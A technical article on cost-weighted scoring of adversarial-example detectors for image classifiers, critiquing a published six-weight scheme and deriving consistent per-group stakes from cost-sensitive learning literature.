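# Cost-weighted scoring of adversarial-example detectors

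## What an adversarial-example detector decides and how its decisions are counted

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "stop sign". An attacker can often make it return a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The usual research definition, given in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), is a misclassified image that someone made by perturbing, within some limit, an image the classifier had labelled correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) finds that small perturbations also change the predictions of newer models of the CLIP type, which match pictures with text descriptions.

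One defence against adversarial examples is to harden the classifier, and another is to leave it unchanged and add a detector. The detector either accepts the classifier's label or flags the image as suspect and withholds the label, but it does not correct the label. What happens after a flag depends on the application. Xu and colleagues mention an autonomous drone that returns to its base.

Detecting adversarial examples is closely tied to hardening a classifier against them, though researchers turned to detection partly because it looked easier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands all attacks up to some distance can be used to build a classifier that withstands attacks up to half that distance, though the classifier would be impractically slow. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results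 would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known. Published detection rates, including the ones below, are therefore best read as rates against the attacks used in each test.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold. Feature squeezing, for example, makes a simplified copy of the image, with fewer colours or some smoothing, runs the classifier on both versions, and adds up the differences between the two lists of class probabilities. The sum ranges from 0 for complete agreement to 2 for complete disagreement. Ordinary images cluster near 0 and adversarial ones near 2. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues set the threshold of their best detector at 1.1402 and flag any image that scores above it. A lower threshold flags more adversarial images but also more ordinary ones.

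### Three groups and six outcomes

Images can be grouped by whether the classifier labels them correctly and, if it doesn't, whether an attacker caused the error. A *correct image* is an unattacked image that the classifier labels correctly. A *misclassified image* is an unattacked image that the classifier labels wrongly. A *forged image*, also called a successful adversarial example, is one that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it wrongly. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) sorts its test images into these three groups. The detector has two possible outputs for each group, so there are six outcomes, which the paper letters A to F and weights individually.

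| | Detector accepts | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image | A: right label stands | D: right label withheld (false alarm) |
| Misclassified image | E: ordinary error goes through | B: ordinary error stopped |
| Forged image | F: attack succeeds | C: attack stopped |

Alkhowaiter and colleagues describe an image in outcome B as "correctly identified as forged", although nobody forged it. The wording is loose, but there is a reason to count the decision as right. A wrong label can do harm whatever caused it, so a detector that withholds one is useful, even if by accident.

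### Acceptance rates, shares and the ROC curve

The *acceptance rate* of a group is the fraction of its images that the detector accepts at a given threshold. The rates for correctly classified, misclassified and forged images are $a_c$, $a_m$ and $a_f$. The threshold determines all three rates, which together form an *operating point*. An operator with one score and one threshold therefore cannot apply a stricter threshold to forged images alone.

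The *share* of a group, also called its base rate or prior, is the fraction of all incoming images that belong to it. The three shares $\pi_c$, $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ add up to 1. Multiplying a group's share by the rate of an outcome within that group gives the frequency of that outcome among all images. For example, $\pi_f a_f$ is the fraction of all images that are forgeries the detector lets through, and $\pi_c(1-a_c)$ is the fraction that are false alarms.

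Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images. It labels 9,000 correctly and misclassifies 900, and the other 100 are forged. If the detector accepts 98% of the correctly labelled images, 80% of the misclassified ones and 30% of the forgeries, it withholds 180 right labels and lets through 720 ordinary errors and 30 forgeries. The acceptance rates depend on the detector and the attacks it meets, but the proportions of the three kinds of image depend on where the detector runs, and a test set can represent those proportions poorly. Xu and colleagues tested on equal numbers of legitimate and adversarial images, though they noted that real traffic is mostly benign.

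Most evaluations use only two groups, "clean" and "adversarial". A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (the fraction of adversarial images that the detector flags) against the false-alarm rate (the fraction of clean images that it flags) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

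The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose one, and a detector with a high AUC can still be mediocre at a particular threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a reduced version of their detector on a vision-language model and measured an AUC of 94.69%. At the threshold where it flagged 5% of clean images, it caught 74.10% of adversarial ones.

A two-group curve also has no place for misclassified images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, a method for carrying a detector over from one classifier to another, give clean images the label 0 and adversarial images the label 1, and use AUC as the main measure. Their classifiers get 85.0% of clean images right, so about 15 in every 100 "clean" images carry a wrong label. If the detector flags one of those, the curve records a false alarm. The false-alarm rate on such a curve is really a mixture:

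$$\frac{\pi_c(1-a_c)+\pi_m(1-a_m)}{\pi_c+\pi_m}$$

Counting correctly classified and misclassified clean images together can rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly and 15% incorrectly. One detector flags 4% of the correctly classified images and 40% of the misclassified ones, for a false-alarm rate of 9.4%. Another flags 6% of both, for a rate of 6%. The first withholds fewer correct labels and many more wrong ones, yet at an equal detection rate the curve shows it as the worse detector. A tester can instead drop the misclassified images beforehand. The false-alarm rate then measures only how often the detector flags correctly classified images, but the curve doesn't show how it handles misclassified ones, which will still occur in practice.

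Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found the same fault in a neighbouring field, the detection of images unlike the training data. Researchers there commonly state that they want to catch classifier errors, but then test whether their method can spot an "outlier". The usual protocol rewards a method for accepting a familiar-looking image even when the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues want testers to use the classifier's actual failures instead. They make one exception for tests on images from entirely new classes, where they remove the ordinary misclassifications because penalising a method for missing those would blur the question under study. That seems reasonable for a narrow research question, but it doesn't help someone who has to run the detector.

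Another measure keeps the misclassified images in the total but gives no credit for catching them. The "end-to-end accuracy" in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) counts the clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector passes, plus the adversarial images that the detector blocks. In the table, A and C each earn one point and B earns none, so this measure is already an implicit weighting.

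### Attacks that fail

An attacker can alter an image without changing the label the classifier gives it. Such an image is neither clean, because someone attacked it, nor a successful adversarial example, because its label is still correct. Researchers have handled these cases differently, and this affects their results.

Xu and colleagues count successful attacks, failed attacks and legitimate images separately. Their best detectors flagged the following fractions.

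| Test images | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Legitimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

Failed attacks fall in between, as expected, since an alteration that has not changed the label tends to leave a smaller gap between the classifier's outputs on the original and the simplified copy. Counting them separately is also useful in practice. A flag on a failed attack can warn the operator of an online classifier that a client is probing it, before the client finds an image that works, whereas a flag on a legitimate image is always unwelcome. Xu and colleagues leave failed attacks out when they compute the AUC because they consider it unclear what the right output for them would be.

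Changing only the denominator can move a detection rate by almost ten points. In a comparison on MNIST, with the threshold held fixed, feature squeezing caught 69.08% of all adversarial images but 78.75% of the successful ones. On CIFAR-10 the rates differed by only a point, at 60.87% and 61.88%. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, tests detectors against successful attacks, while *Provable Adversarial Detection* divides by all adversarial samples, so rates from the two papers may not be comparable.

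*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) holds that failed attacks don't need to be detected. It proposes an "undetected rate", which is the fraction of all attacked images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. This equals the attack's success rate multiplied by the fraction of successful attacks that the detector accepts. The undetected rate measures the remaining danger, which is what matters to a user of the whole system. It is less suitable for measuring the detector itself, because it also falls when only the classifier improves.

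The undetected rate, the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, depends on the classifier as well as the detector. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers under the same attack, an ordinary one and one given adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels. The ordinary classifier labels 95.36% of clean images and 0.22% of attacked images correctly, and the adversarially trained one labels 82.67% and 53.58% correctly. If a detector accepts one in five of the successful attacks on either classifier, the undetected rate is about 20% for the ordinary classifier and about 9% for the adversarially trained one.

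With more than half of the attacked images keeping their right label, Pang and colleagues argue that a detector should reject an image because the classifier will get it wrong, and not because someone attacked it. Applied to 10,000 clean test images and an attacked copy of each, their percentages for the hardened classifier give these totals under three ways of counting:

| What the detector should flag | To flag | To accept | Left out |
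|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacked image | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Attacked images with a wrong label | 4,642 | 10,000 | 5,358 |
| Every image with a wrong label | 6,375 | 13,625 | 0 |

A detector that recognises attacks perfectly would make no mistakes under the rule "flag every attacked image". If the rule is instead "flag every wrong label", the same detector catches 4,642 of 6,375 wrong labels (73%) and withholds 5,358 right ones, which is 39% of those it should accept. This problem hardly arises for the ordinary classifier, because only 22 of its 10,000 attacked images keep the right label.

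The argument for judging detectors by whether they catch wrong labels is strong where the label causes the harm, but it is harder to act on. An ideal score would be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, but nobody knows that label when the image comes in. Pang and colleagues compared scores using thresholds that reject at most 5% of correctly labelled images. The ideal score raises the hardened classifier's accuracy on the attacked images that pass from 53.58% to 88.75%, while the classifier's own confidence raises it only to 57.23%. Their method trains an extra output to estimate the ideal score.

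Alkhowaiter and colleagues first set aside the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, 22.54% of their test set, and then attack the rest. They put an image in the forged group if the attack works and in the correct group if it fails. On the figures for the hardened classifier, and assuming that no attack accidentally corrects a wrong label, 10,000 images would split into 1,733 misclassified, 2,909 forged and 5,358 correct. The share of forged images therefore depends on the strength of the attack, and need not match how often attacks occur in practice. The rule also counts any flag on a failed attack as an ordinary false alarm, outcome D. An operator who values the early warning that Xu and colleagues describe would need a fourth group for failed attacks, with two more outcomes.

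### From counts to a threshold

In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them forged, a stricter threshold might accept 90% of correctly classified images, 55% of misclassified ones and 10% of forged ones. Accepted forgeries would then fall from 30 to 10 and accepted ordinary errors from 720 to 495, but correct labels withheld as false alarms would rise from 180 to 900. If every mistake counts equally, the looser threshold is much better, with 930 mistakes against 1,405. If an accepted forgery does as much harm as 25 false alarms, and an accepted ordinary error as much as one, the stricter threshold is slightly better.

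The acceptance rates, the ROC curve and the AUC do not provide that 25. Some testers avoid needing it by capping the false-alarm rate, as Xu and colleagues do at 5%. Weighting the six outcomes is an attempt to determine directly which threshold an operator should use when some errors matter more than others.

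## A published scheme with six weights

Alkhowaiter and colleagues give each of the six outcomes its own weight and use the weighted total to choose the detector's threshold. Their detector is simple, which makes the whole procedure easy to follow. The published results are harder to interpret, because some of the tables are inconsistent with each other and the main accuracy figures don't mean what they appear to mean.

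### The detector and its threshold

Two classifiers examine each image. The main one is ResNet-34, a neural network with 34 layers, which returns its most likely label. The second is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, that together give every label a probability. The forest returns its $k$ most likely labels. The detector accepts the network's label if it is on that list and flags the image otherwise. In the paper's example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a speed limit of 70. The forest's three most likely labels are "stop", "roundabout" and "no entry", so the detector flags the image.

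The authors chose a forest because the common attacks use the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A forest has no gradients to exploit, and its accuracy was almost the same on attacked images as on clean ones. A second neural network would have been a poor check because images altered to fool ResNet-34 also fooled two other networks, VGG16 and DenseNet, about as often.

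The forest is a much weaker classifier than the network. The right label is among the forest's top 22 for about 77% of the test images, which is roughly how often the network's top label is right. Because the forest can only reject a label, its mistakes never replace a right label with a wrong one, but they do cause false alarms.

The threshold is $k$. In effect, the suspicion score is the position of the network's label in the forest's ranking, and the detector flags any image whose label ranks below place $k$. At $k=1$ it accepts an image only if the two classifiers agree on their first choice, and at $k=100$, with 100 possible labels, it accepts every image. Raising $k$ can only add acceptances, so it produces more of the good outcome A (a correct label is accepted) and of the bad outcomes E and F (an ordinary error or a forgery is accepted).

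In the tests, the attacker knows the network and knows that some detector is present, but not which one. Alkhowaiter and colleagues leave attacks aimed at both classifiers to future work, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who knows about the forest.

### Test images and attacks

The images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the collection has 100 classes with 100 test images each, or 10,000 in all. In Algorithm 1, the sorting already described, the authors attack only the images that the network labels correctly. Under every attack, this puts about 2,254 images in the misclassified group and divides the remaining 7,746 between the correct and forged groups. The authors ran four attacks, one at a time.

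| Attack | Method | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | One step along the gradient, of size 0.007 | 65.75% |
| DeepFool | Up to 50 steps towards the nearest boundary between labels | 99.92% |
| CW (Carlini and Wagner) | 50 steps of a search for the smallest change that works | 98.64% |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | 40 small steps, with a total limit of 0.03 | 98.83% |

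Before introducing any weights, the authors compare their detector with four others by AUC, leaving out the misclassified images. With $k=1$ it scores 97.57% against DeepFool, 98.21% against CW and 96.49% against PGD, well ahead of the best rival on DeepFool and PGD. Against FGSM it scores only 86.62%, but setting $k=22$ raises that to 94.17%, just above the best rival's 93.65%. An ROC curve normally covers every threshold, so it is odd that the AUC depends on $k$, and the paper doesn't explain why it does.

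The comparison with other detectors is also weaker than it looks. All 16 scores for the other detectors match, to two decimal places, the CIFAR-100 results published earlier in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019). Those detectors were therefore probably tested on a different network and against differently tuned attacks. The earlier results also used only the network's penultimate layer, although several of the methods were designed to use all layers.

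### The weighted score

To choose $k$, Alkhowaiter and colleagues minimise this function over the whole numbers from 1 to 100:

$$f(k)=C_dN_d+C_eN_e+C_fN_f-C_aN_a-C_bN_b-C_cN_c$$

Each $N$ is the number of test images that end in one of the outcomes A to F at that value of $k$, and each $C$ is the weight of that outcome. All six weights are positive. Losses from wrong decisions (D, E and F) raise the score, and gains from right ones (A, B and C) lower it, so the best $k$ is the one with the lowest score. There are only 100 settings to try, so Algorithm 3 computes the score for each.

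The scheme's weights for autonomous driving are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 for the gains A, B and C, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for the losses D, E and F. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them forged, the looser threshold gives losses of 258 and gains of 2,699, for a score of −2,441. The stricter threshold reduces the losses slightly, to 246.5, but also reduces the gains to 2,515.5, for a score of −2,269. Lower scores are better, so the looser threshold wins even with weights meant to penalize missed forgeries heavily, because only 1% of the images are forged.

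Algorithm 3 contains an error as printed. For each image, it checks whether the image is both correct and accepted, and if not, it adds one to $N_d$, the count of false alarms. A misclassified or forged image always fails that test, so it is also counted as a false alarm. The same error affects $N_e$ and $N_f$. It doesn't change the choice of $k$, because the number of surplus images in each count is the same at every $k$. The whole curve shifts up or down, but its lowest point stays at the same $k$.

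The authors choose $k$ on the same test images they use to report results. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) are more careful in a later paper, *A Few Large Shifts*, where they set their detector's threshold on clean images reserved for that purpose.

### Weights for four applications

The authors suggest weights for four uses of an image classifier.

| Outcome | Autonomous driving | Healthcare | Attendance by face recognition | Inappropriate content |
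|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right label stands (gain) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: detector stops an ordinary error (gain) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C: detector stops an attack (gain) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D: false alarm (loss) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| E: ordinary error goes through (loss) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| F: attack succeeds (loss) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weights reflect the authors' general argument that a successful attack usually does far more damage than an ordinary error. If a car's classifier labels a stop sign as a red balloon, they reason, the mistake is obvious, but an attacker can make it label the stop sign as a speed limit sign and cause a crash. For driving, they therefore give F by far the largest weight. They also give C more weight than A because they think catching an attack matters more than classifying an ordinary sign correctly.

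In healthcare, they expect a physician to check the system's output and notice most failures, so they put the most weight on letting correct labels through. For attendance checks, they consider attacks rare and the harm small, so they again favour the gains from correct decisions.

The weights for inappropriate content don't match the reason given for them. The authors describe the cost of an attack there as medium, lower than in driving but higher than in face recognition, yet they set F at 0.1 for inappropriate content and 0.2 for face recognition. A forged image always earns either C or F, so the gain for catching a forgery can be added to F, but the totals are still in the wrong order, at 0.3 for inappropriate content and 0.4 for face recognition. An operator who agrees with the authors' description would need different weights.

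Alkhowaiter and colleagues offer the weights as examples for users to replace with their own expert judgement. They apply all four sets of weights to the same network and the same CIFAR-100 photographs, which show things like beavers, orchids, wardrobes and tractors, but no road signs or medical scans. The results can therefore show how the chosen threshold responds to the weights, but not how well the detector would work in a car or a clinic.

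### The thresholds that the weights select

Under the FGSM attack, the four sets of weights lead to four different thresholds. Under the three stronger attacks, they all lead to $k=1$.

| Application | Chosen $k$, FGSM | Accuracy, FGSM | Chosen $k$, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 1 | 81.14% | 1 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 77.66% | 1 |
| Attendance by face recognition | 3 | 79.06% | 1 |
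| Inappropriate content | 14 | 70.14% | 1 |

With $k=1$, every application has the same threshold and therefore the same reported accuracy, which is 89.84% under DeepFool, 89.68% under CW and 90.04% under PGD. These figures appear as AUC scores in the paper's caption but as accuracies in the column headings and the text.

In the FGSM results, as expected, driving has a heavy penalty for a missed forgery and gets the strictest threshold, while inappropriate content has the lightest penalty and gets the loosest. (The paper's discussion attributes the change in $k$ from 1 to 14 to an increase in the weight of F, but that weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1.) Accuracy drops as $k$ rises, so choosing among these four settings by accuracy alone would give $k=1$ every time. The weights for inappropriate content lead to a threshold with accuracy 11 points lower but fewer false alarms.

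The paper reports neither the values of $f(k)$ nor the six counts behind them, so readers can't tell whether that trade is a good one. The minimum might be sharp, or $k=10$ and $k=20$ might do almost as well as $k=14$. Without the counts, readers also can't try their own weights.

The best setting also depends on the classifier. ViT-B/16 is more accurate than ResNet-34 and labels 92.58% of clean images correctly. With ViT-B/16 as the classifier, the AUC under FGSM was 78.90% at $k=1$ and 89.49% at $k=40$. The paper doesn't repeat the weighted search for that network.

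Alkhowaiter and colleagues attribute the lack of variation under DeepFool, CW and PGD to attack success rates they call "exemplary or unrealistic". Real attackers, they argue, don't know the model or its training data and would succeed much less often. They regard FGSM as the proper demonstration, and accept that adjusting the threshold is useless for a system this vulnerable. Their explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since when nearly every attack works, hardly any correctly classified images are left for a looser threshold to save. But the weights still made no difference in three of the four experiments, and the one successful demonstration depends on an attack of a particular strength.

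### What the accuracy figures count

The authors also report that including misclassified images improves the system's accuracy. For each application, they give the accuracy under FGSM without and with those images. For driving, it rises from 62.81% to 81.14%.

If $k$ is the same for both figures, 62.81% can't be a fraction of the 7,746 images that remain after removing the misclassified ones. If it were, the detector would have made 4,865 right decisions without the misclassified images and 8,114 with them. The additional 3,249 right decisions would have to come from flagging misclassified images, but there are only 2,254 of those. The other three applications lead to the same contradiction.

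| Application | Accuracy without misclassified images | Accuracy with them | Flagged errors needed if the first figure is out of 7,746 | Flagged errors if both are out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 62.81% | 81.14% | 3,249 | 1,833 |
| Healthcare | 63.20% | 77.66% | 2,871 | 1,446 |
| Attendance | 61.66% | 79.60% | 3,184 | 1,794 |
| Inappropriate content | 60.08% | 70.14% | 2,360 | 1,006 |

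Both figures must therefore be fractions of all 10,000 images. The last column then gives possible numbers, and they fall as $k$ rises from 1 to 3, 5 and 14, as they should, since a longer list lets more errors through. (The accuracy for attendance is 79.60% here but 79.06% in the table of chosen thresholds. Alkhowaiter (2023), in *Detecting Manipulated and Adversarial Images*, a dissertation, repeats both numbers, and the argument holds with either.)

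So the improvement comes from the scoring. The "without" figure leaves the misclassified images in the denominator but gives no credit for flagging them, and the "with" figure gives that credit. The detector makes the same decisions in both cases. A fair comparison divides each number of right decisions by the number of images it concerns:

| Application | Right decisions on correct and forged images | Right decisions on misclassified images | Right decisions on all images |
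|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 81.1% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Healthcare | 81.6% | 64.2% | 77.7% |
| Attendance | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Inappropriate content | 77.6% | 44.6% | 70.1% |

On this basis, including the misclassified images leaves accuracy unchanged for driving and attendance and lowers it for the other two. Still, at $k=1$ the detector stops about four in five of the network's ordinary errors, although it was designed to catch attacks. It also raises an unknown number of false alarms, because the published figures combine right decisions on correctly classified images with right decisions on forged ones.

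### How many images the attacks forged

Separating those two groups requires knowing how many images each attack forged, and the paper's tables conflict on this. Alkhowaiter and colleagues also report the network's accuracy under each attack: 34.25% for FGSM, 25.78% for DeepFool, 25.77% for CW and 22.58% for PGD. Accuracy and success rate add up to exactly 100% for FGSM, but to between 121% and 126% for the other three attacks. Totals above 100% are contradictory, because a network that still labels a quarter of the images correctly can't have been fooled on 99.92% of them.

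The detector's own results favour the table that gives DeepFool a success rate of 99.92% over the one that gives the network an accuracy of 25.78% under attack. The misclassified images and the forest are the same under every attack, so at $k=1$ the detector should again flag 1,833 ordinary errors. Under DeepFool it makes 8,984 right decisions in total, which leaves 7,151 on the correct and forged images. If the accuracy of 25.78% is right, there were 2,578 correct images and 5,168 forged ones. Even if the detector caught every forgery, it must then have accepted at least 1,983 of the correct images, or 77%. The forest's first guess would have to be right for all of these, yet over the whole test set the forest needs 22 guesses to reach 77%. If the success rate of 99.92% is right instead, there were about 7,740 forged images and 6 correct ones, and the detector caught roughly 92% of the forgeries,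 which is much more plausible.

The following counts therefore use the success rates, taken as fractions of the 7,746 images that Algorithm 1 attacks.

| Attack | Misclassified | Forged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2,254 | 5,093 | 2,653 |
| DeepFool | 2,254 | 7,740 | 6 |
| CW | 2,254 | 7,641 | 105 |
| PGD | 2,254 | 7,655 | 91 |

The FGSM row is the least certain. Its two percentages add up to 100%, so its success rate may include every wrong label among the 10,000 images, even the ordinary errors. In that case there were 4,321 forged images and 3,425 correct ones. For the other attacks, including the ordinary errors changes the counts by about 30 images at most.

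Because so few images are classified correctly, the accuracies of about 90% under the stronger attacks are not impressive. A detector that flagged every image would never return a label, yet under DeepFool it would be right on 9,994 of 10,000 images, an accuracy of 99.94%.

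## Setting gains and losses on one baseline

The weighted score of Alkhowaiter and colleagues has six weights, but only three sums of those weights affect the choice of threshold. Changing the threshold moves correctly classified images between "accepted" and "flagged" without changing their total number. For each one that moves from accepted to flagged, the operator loses the gain for outcome A and incurs the loss for outcome D, so only the sum of these two weights matters. The same goes for B and E among misclassified images, and for C and F among forged ones. Each sum is the *stake* of its group, the gain from the right decision plus the loss from the wrong one.

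### Three stakes and two ratios

The number of false alarms, $N_d$, is the size of the correct group minus $N_a$. In the same way, $N_b$ and $N_c$ are the sizes of the misclassified and forged groups minus $N_e$ and $N_f$. Substituting these into the score gives

$$f(k)=K-(C_a+C_d)N_a+(C_b+C_e)N_e+(C_c+C_f)N_f$$

$$K=C_d(N_a+N_d)-C_b(N_b+N_e)-C_c(N_c+N_f)$$

Each bracket in $K$ equals the size of a group, so $K$ is the same for every $k$ and does not affect which $k$ is best.

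In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the stricter threshold withholds 720 more correct labels than the looser one, and stops 225 more ordinary errors and 20 more forgeries. The driving weights give stakes of 0.4 for correct images, 0.4 for misclassified ones and 1.3 for forged ones. The stricter threshold therefore loses 288 on correct labels and gains 90 on ordinary errors and 26 on forgeries. This makes its score 172 lower, at −2,441 compared with −2,269.

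The counting error in the printed Algorithm 3 changes only $K$. In the example, it adds 10,750 to both scores, which become 8,309 and 8,481 and remain 172 apart.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the two-class version in a more readable form. It starts from the cost of a perfect classifier and adds, for each kind of error, the number of errors times the extra cost of each one. In the three-group example, a perfect detector would score −2,840 under the driving weights. The looser threshold scores 399 worse than that, and the stricter one 571 worse.

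Multiplying all three stakes by the same number doesn't change the best threshold either, so only two ratios matter. The table shows the stakes for misclassified and forged images, each divided by the stake for correct ones. Each ratio is the number of false alarms that together weigh as much as one accepted error of that kind.

| Application | Correct | Misclassified | Forged | False alarms per ordinary error | False alarms per missed forgery |
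|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Healthcare | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Attendance by face recognition | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Inappropriate content | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Healthcare and attendance have different weights for C, E and F, but the differences in C and F cancel, leaving only a 0.1 difference in the stake for misclassified images. That difference alone accounts for their different thresholds under FGSM ($k=5$ and $k=3$). Content filtering still has a smaller forged stake than attendance when both are measured in false alarms, contrary to the stated reasons for the weights.

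In three of the four applications, a missed forgery weighs less than a false alarm. Under the healthcare weights, letting two forged images through is better than losing one correct label, since the two forged stakes total 0.8 and the correct stake is 1.1. An ordinary error also outweighs a forgery there, although the listed loss is 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.3 for a successful attack. This is because the gain is 0.4 for stopping an ordinary error and only 0.1 for stopping an attack. Someone choosing the six numbers one at a time would probably not notice this.

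### A cost table with two baselines

Adding a gain to a loss makes sense only if both are measured from the same baseline. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) explains how easy it is to break this rule when writing a cost table.

Elkan's tables assign a cost to every combination of decision and true class. A two-class table is reasonable if the wrong decision costs more than the right one for both classes. If that fails for one class, the same decision is best for both, so there is no need for a classifier. For a detector, the matching condition is that all three stakes are positive, as they are in all four applications. A detector could still be useful if one stake were negative. For example, if ordinary errors were harmless and every flag called out a technician, the operator would prefer to let misclassified images through but might still want to stop forgeries.

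Some changes to a cost table do not change the best decisions. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number only changes the unit, and adding the same amount to every entry only changes the baseline. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, prove that the amount added can also differ by true class without changing the best decisions. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use this to set the cost of every correct decision to zero, which leaves one number per class. The three stakes come from doing the same with three groups.

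Elkan's example of a faulty table comes with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants:

| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Bank approves | 5 | 0 |

A refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether the applicant is good or bad, so both entries in the first row should be equal. The 1 for refusing a good customer is profit the bank failed to make, while the 5 for approving a bad one is money it lost. Elkan imagines a bank with one customer for each cell. Approving the good customer earns 1, approving the bad one loses 5, and the two refusals change nothing, so the bank loses 4 overall. Another bank lends to four good customers and gains 4. The true difference between the banks is 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

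The fault does less damage than the example suggests. A corrected table would put both refusals at 0, a good loan at a cost of −1 and a bad loan at 5. A wrong decision would then cost 1 more than the right one for a good applicant and 5 more for a bad one. These differences are the same in the faulty table, so by the result of O'Brien and colleagues both tables lead to the same loans. The totals in the example disagree because one bank has two good and two bad customers, while the other has four good ones. For a fixed set of applicants, the faulty table also gives the correct differences in total cost between policies. A tutorial for mlr, a machine-learning package, still uses the faulty table, with a note that Elkan considers it economically unreasonable.

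Mixing baselines in a detector's weights does not affect the threshold, provided that each stake is right. However, the total score then means little by itself, and comparing totals from test sets with different proportions of forged images can mislead. Mixed baselines also make the stakes easier to get wrong.

### The price of a flag

A flag usually triggers the same response, such as sending a drone back to its base or having a person look at the image, whether or not the flag was justified. Forged images get no separate response because the detector can't distinguish them from ordinary errors. By Elkan's reasoning, the three entries for flagged images should then be equal.

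Work on classifiers that may decline to answer already follows this rule. *On the Value of ML Models* (Casati, Noël and Yang, 2021) assigns one value to a correct answer, one to a wrong answer and one to abstaining. The value of abstaining doesn't depend on whether the withheld answer would have been right, because that makes no difference to the rest of the process. Subtracting it from the other two values leaves a single ratio that determines the best threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) is slightly more general, since the cost of abstaining may vary with the input, but not with the true label.

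The published healthcare weights give a flag −0.4 on a correct image, +0.4 on a misclassified one and +0.1 on a forged one, although a physician presumably does the same thing in each case. Shifting each group's entries until every flag is worth −0.4 preserves the difference between flagging and accepting within each group, and only the values for accepted images then vary between groups. An accepted correct label is worth +0.7, an accepted ordinary error −0.9 and an accepted forgery −0.8. The shifted weights make it clear that accepting an ordinary error counts as slightly worse than accepting an attack, a judgement an expert could endorse or reject.

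Catching an attacker can bring a benefit beyond the loss it avoids. In Elkan's table for card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs \$20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings in \$20 because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it isn't. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) assign the same fixed cost to every alert, right or wrong, because the bank has to contact the card holder either way. In their table, catching a fraud counts only as a loss avoided.

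For a payment of 1,000, Elkan's stakes are 40 if the payment is legitimate and 1,020 if it is fraudulent. Höppner and colleagues' stakes are 10 and 990, with an alert cost of 10. The fraud stakes are almost the same, but a missed fraud weighs as much as 25.5 false alarms in Elkan's table and 99 in Höppner and colleagues' table. Most of this gap comes from the cost of a false alarm, for which Elkan counts an annoyed customer and a lost commission, while Höppner and colleagues count a phone call. Adding a bonus for catching criminals makes much less difference here.

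### A consistent table

Elkan recommends writing the table in benefits, measured from the operator's position just before the decision. For a detector, the unit can be the value of one correct label left unflagged. Suppose that acting on an ordinary error loses 2, acting on a forged label loses 20, and using the fallback after any flag loses 0.2.

| | Correct | Misclassified | Forged |
|---|---|---|---|
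| Accept | +1 | −2 | −20 |
| Flag | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stake | 1.2 | 1.8 | 19.8 |

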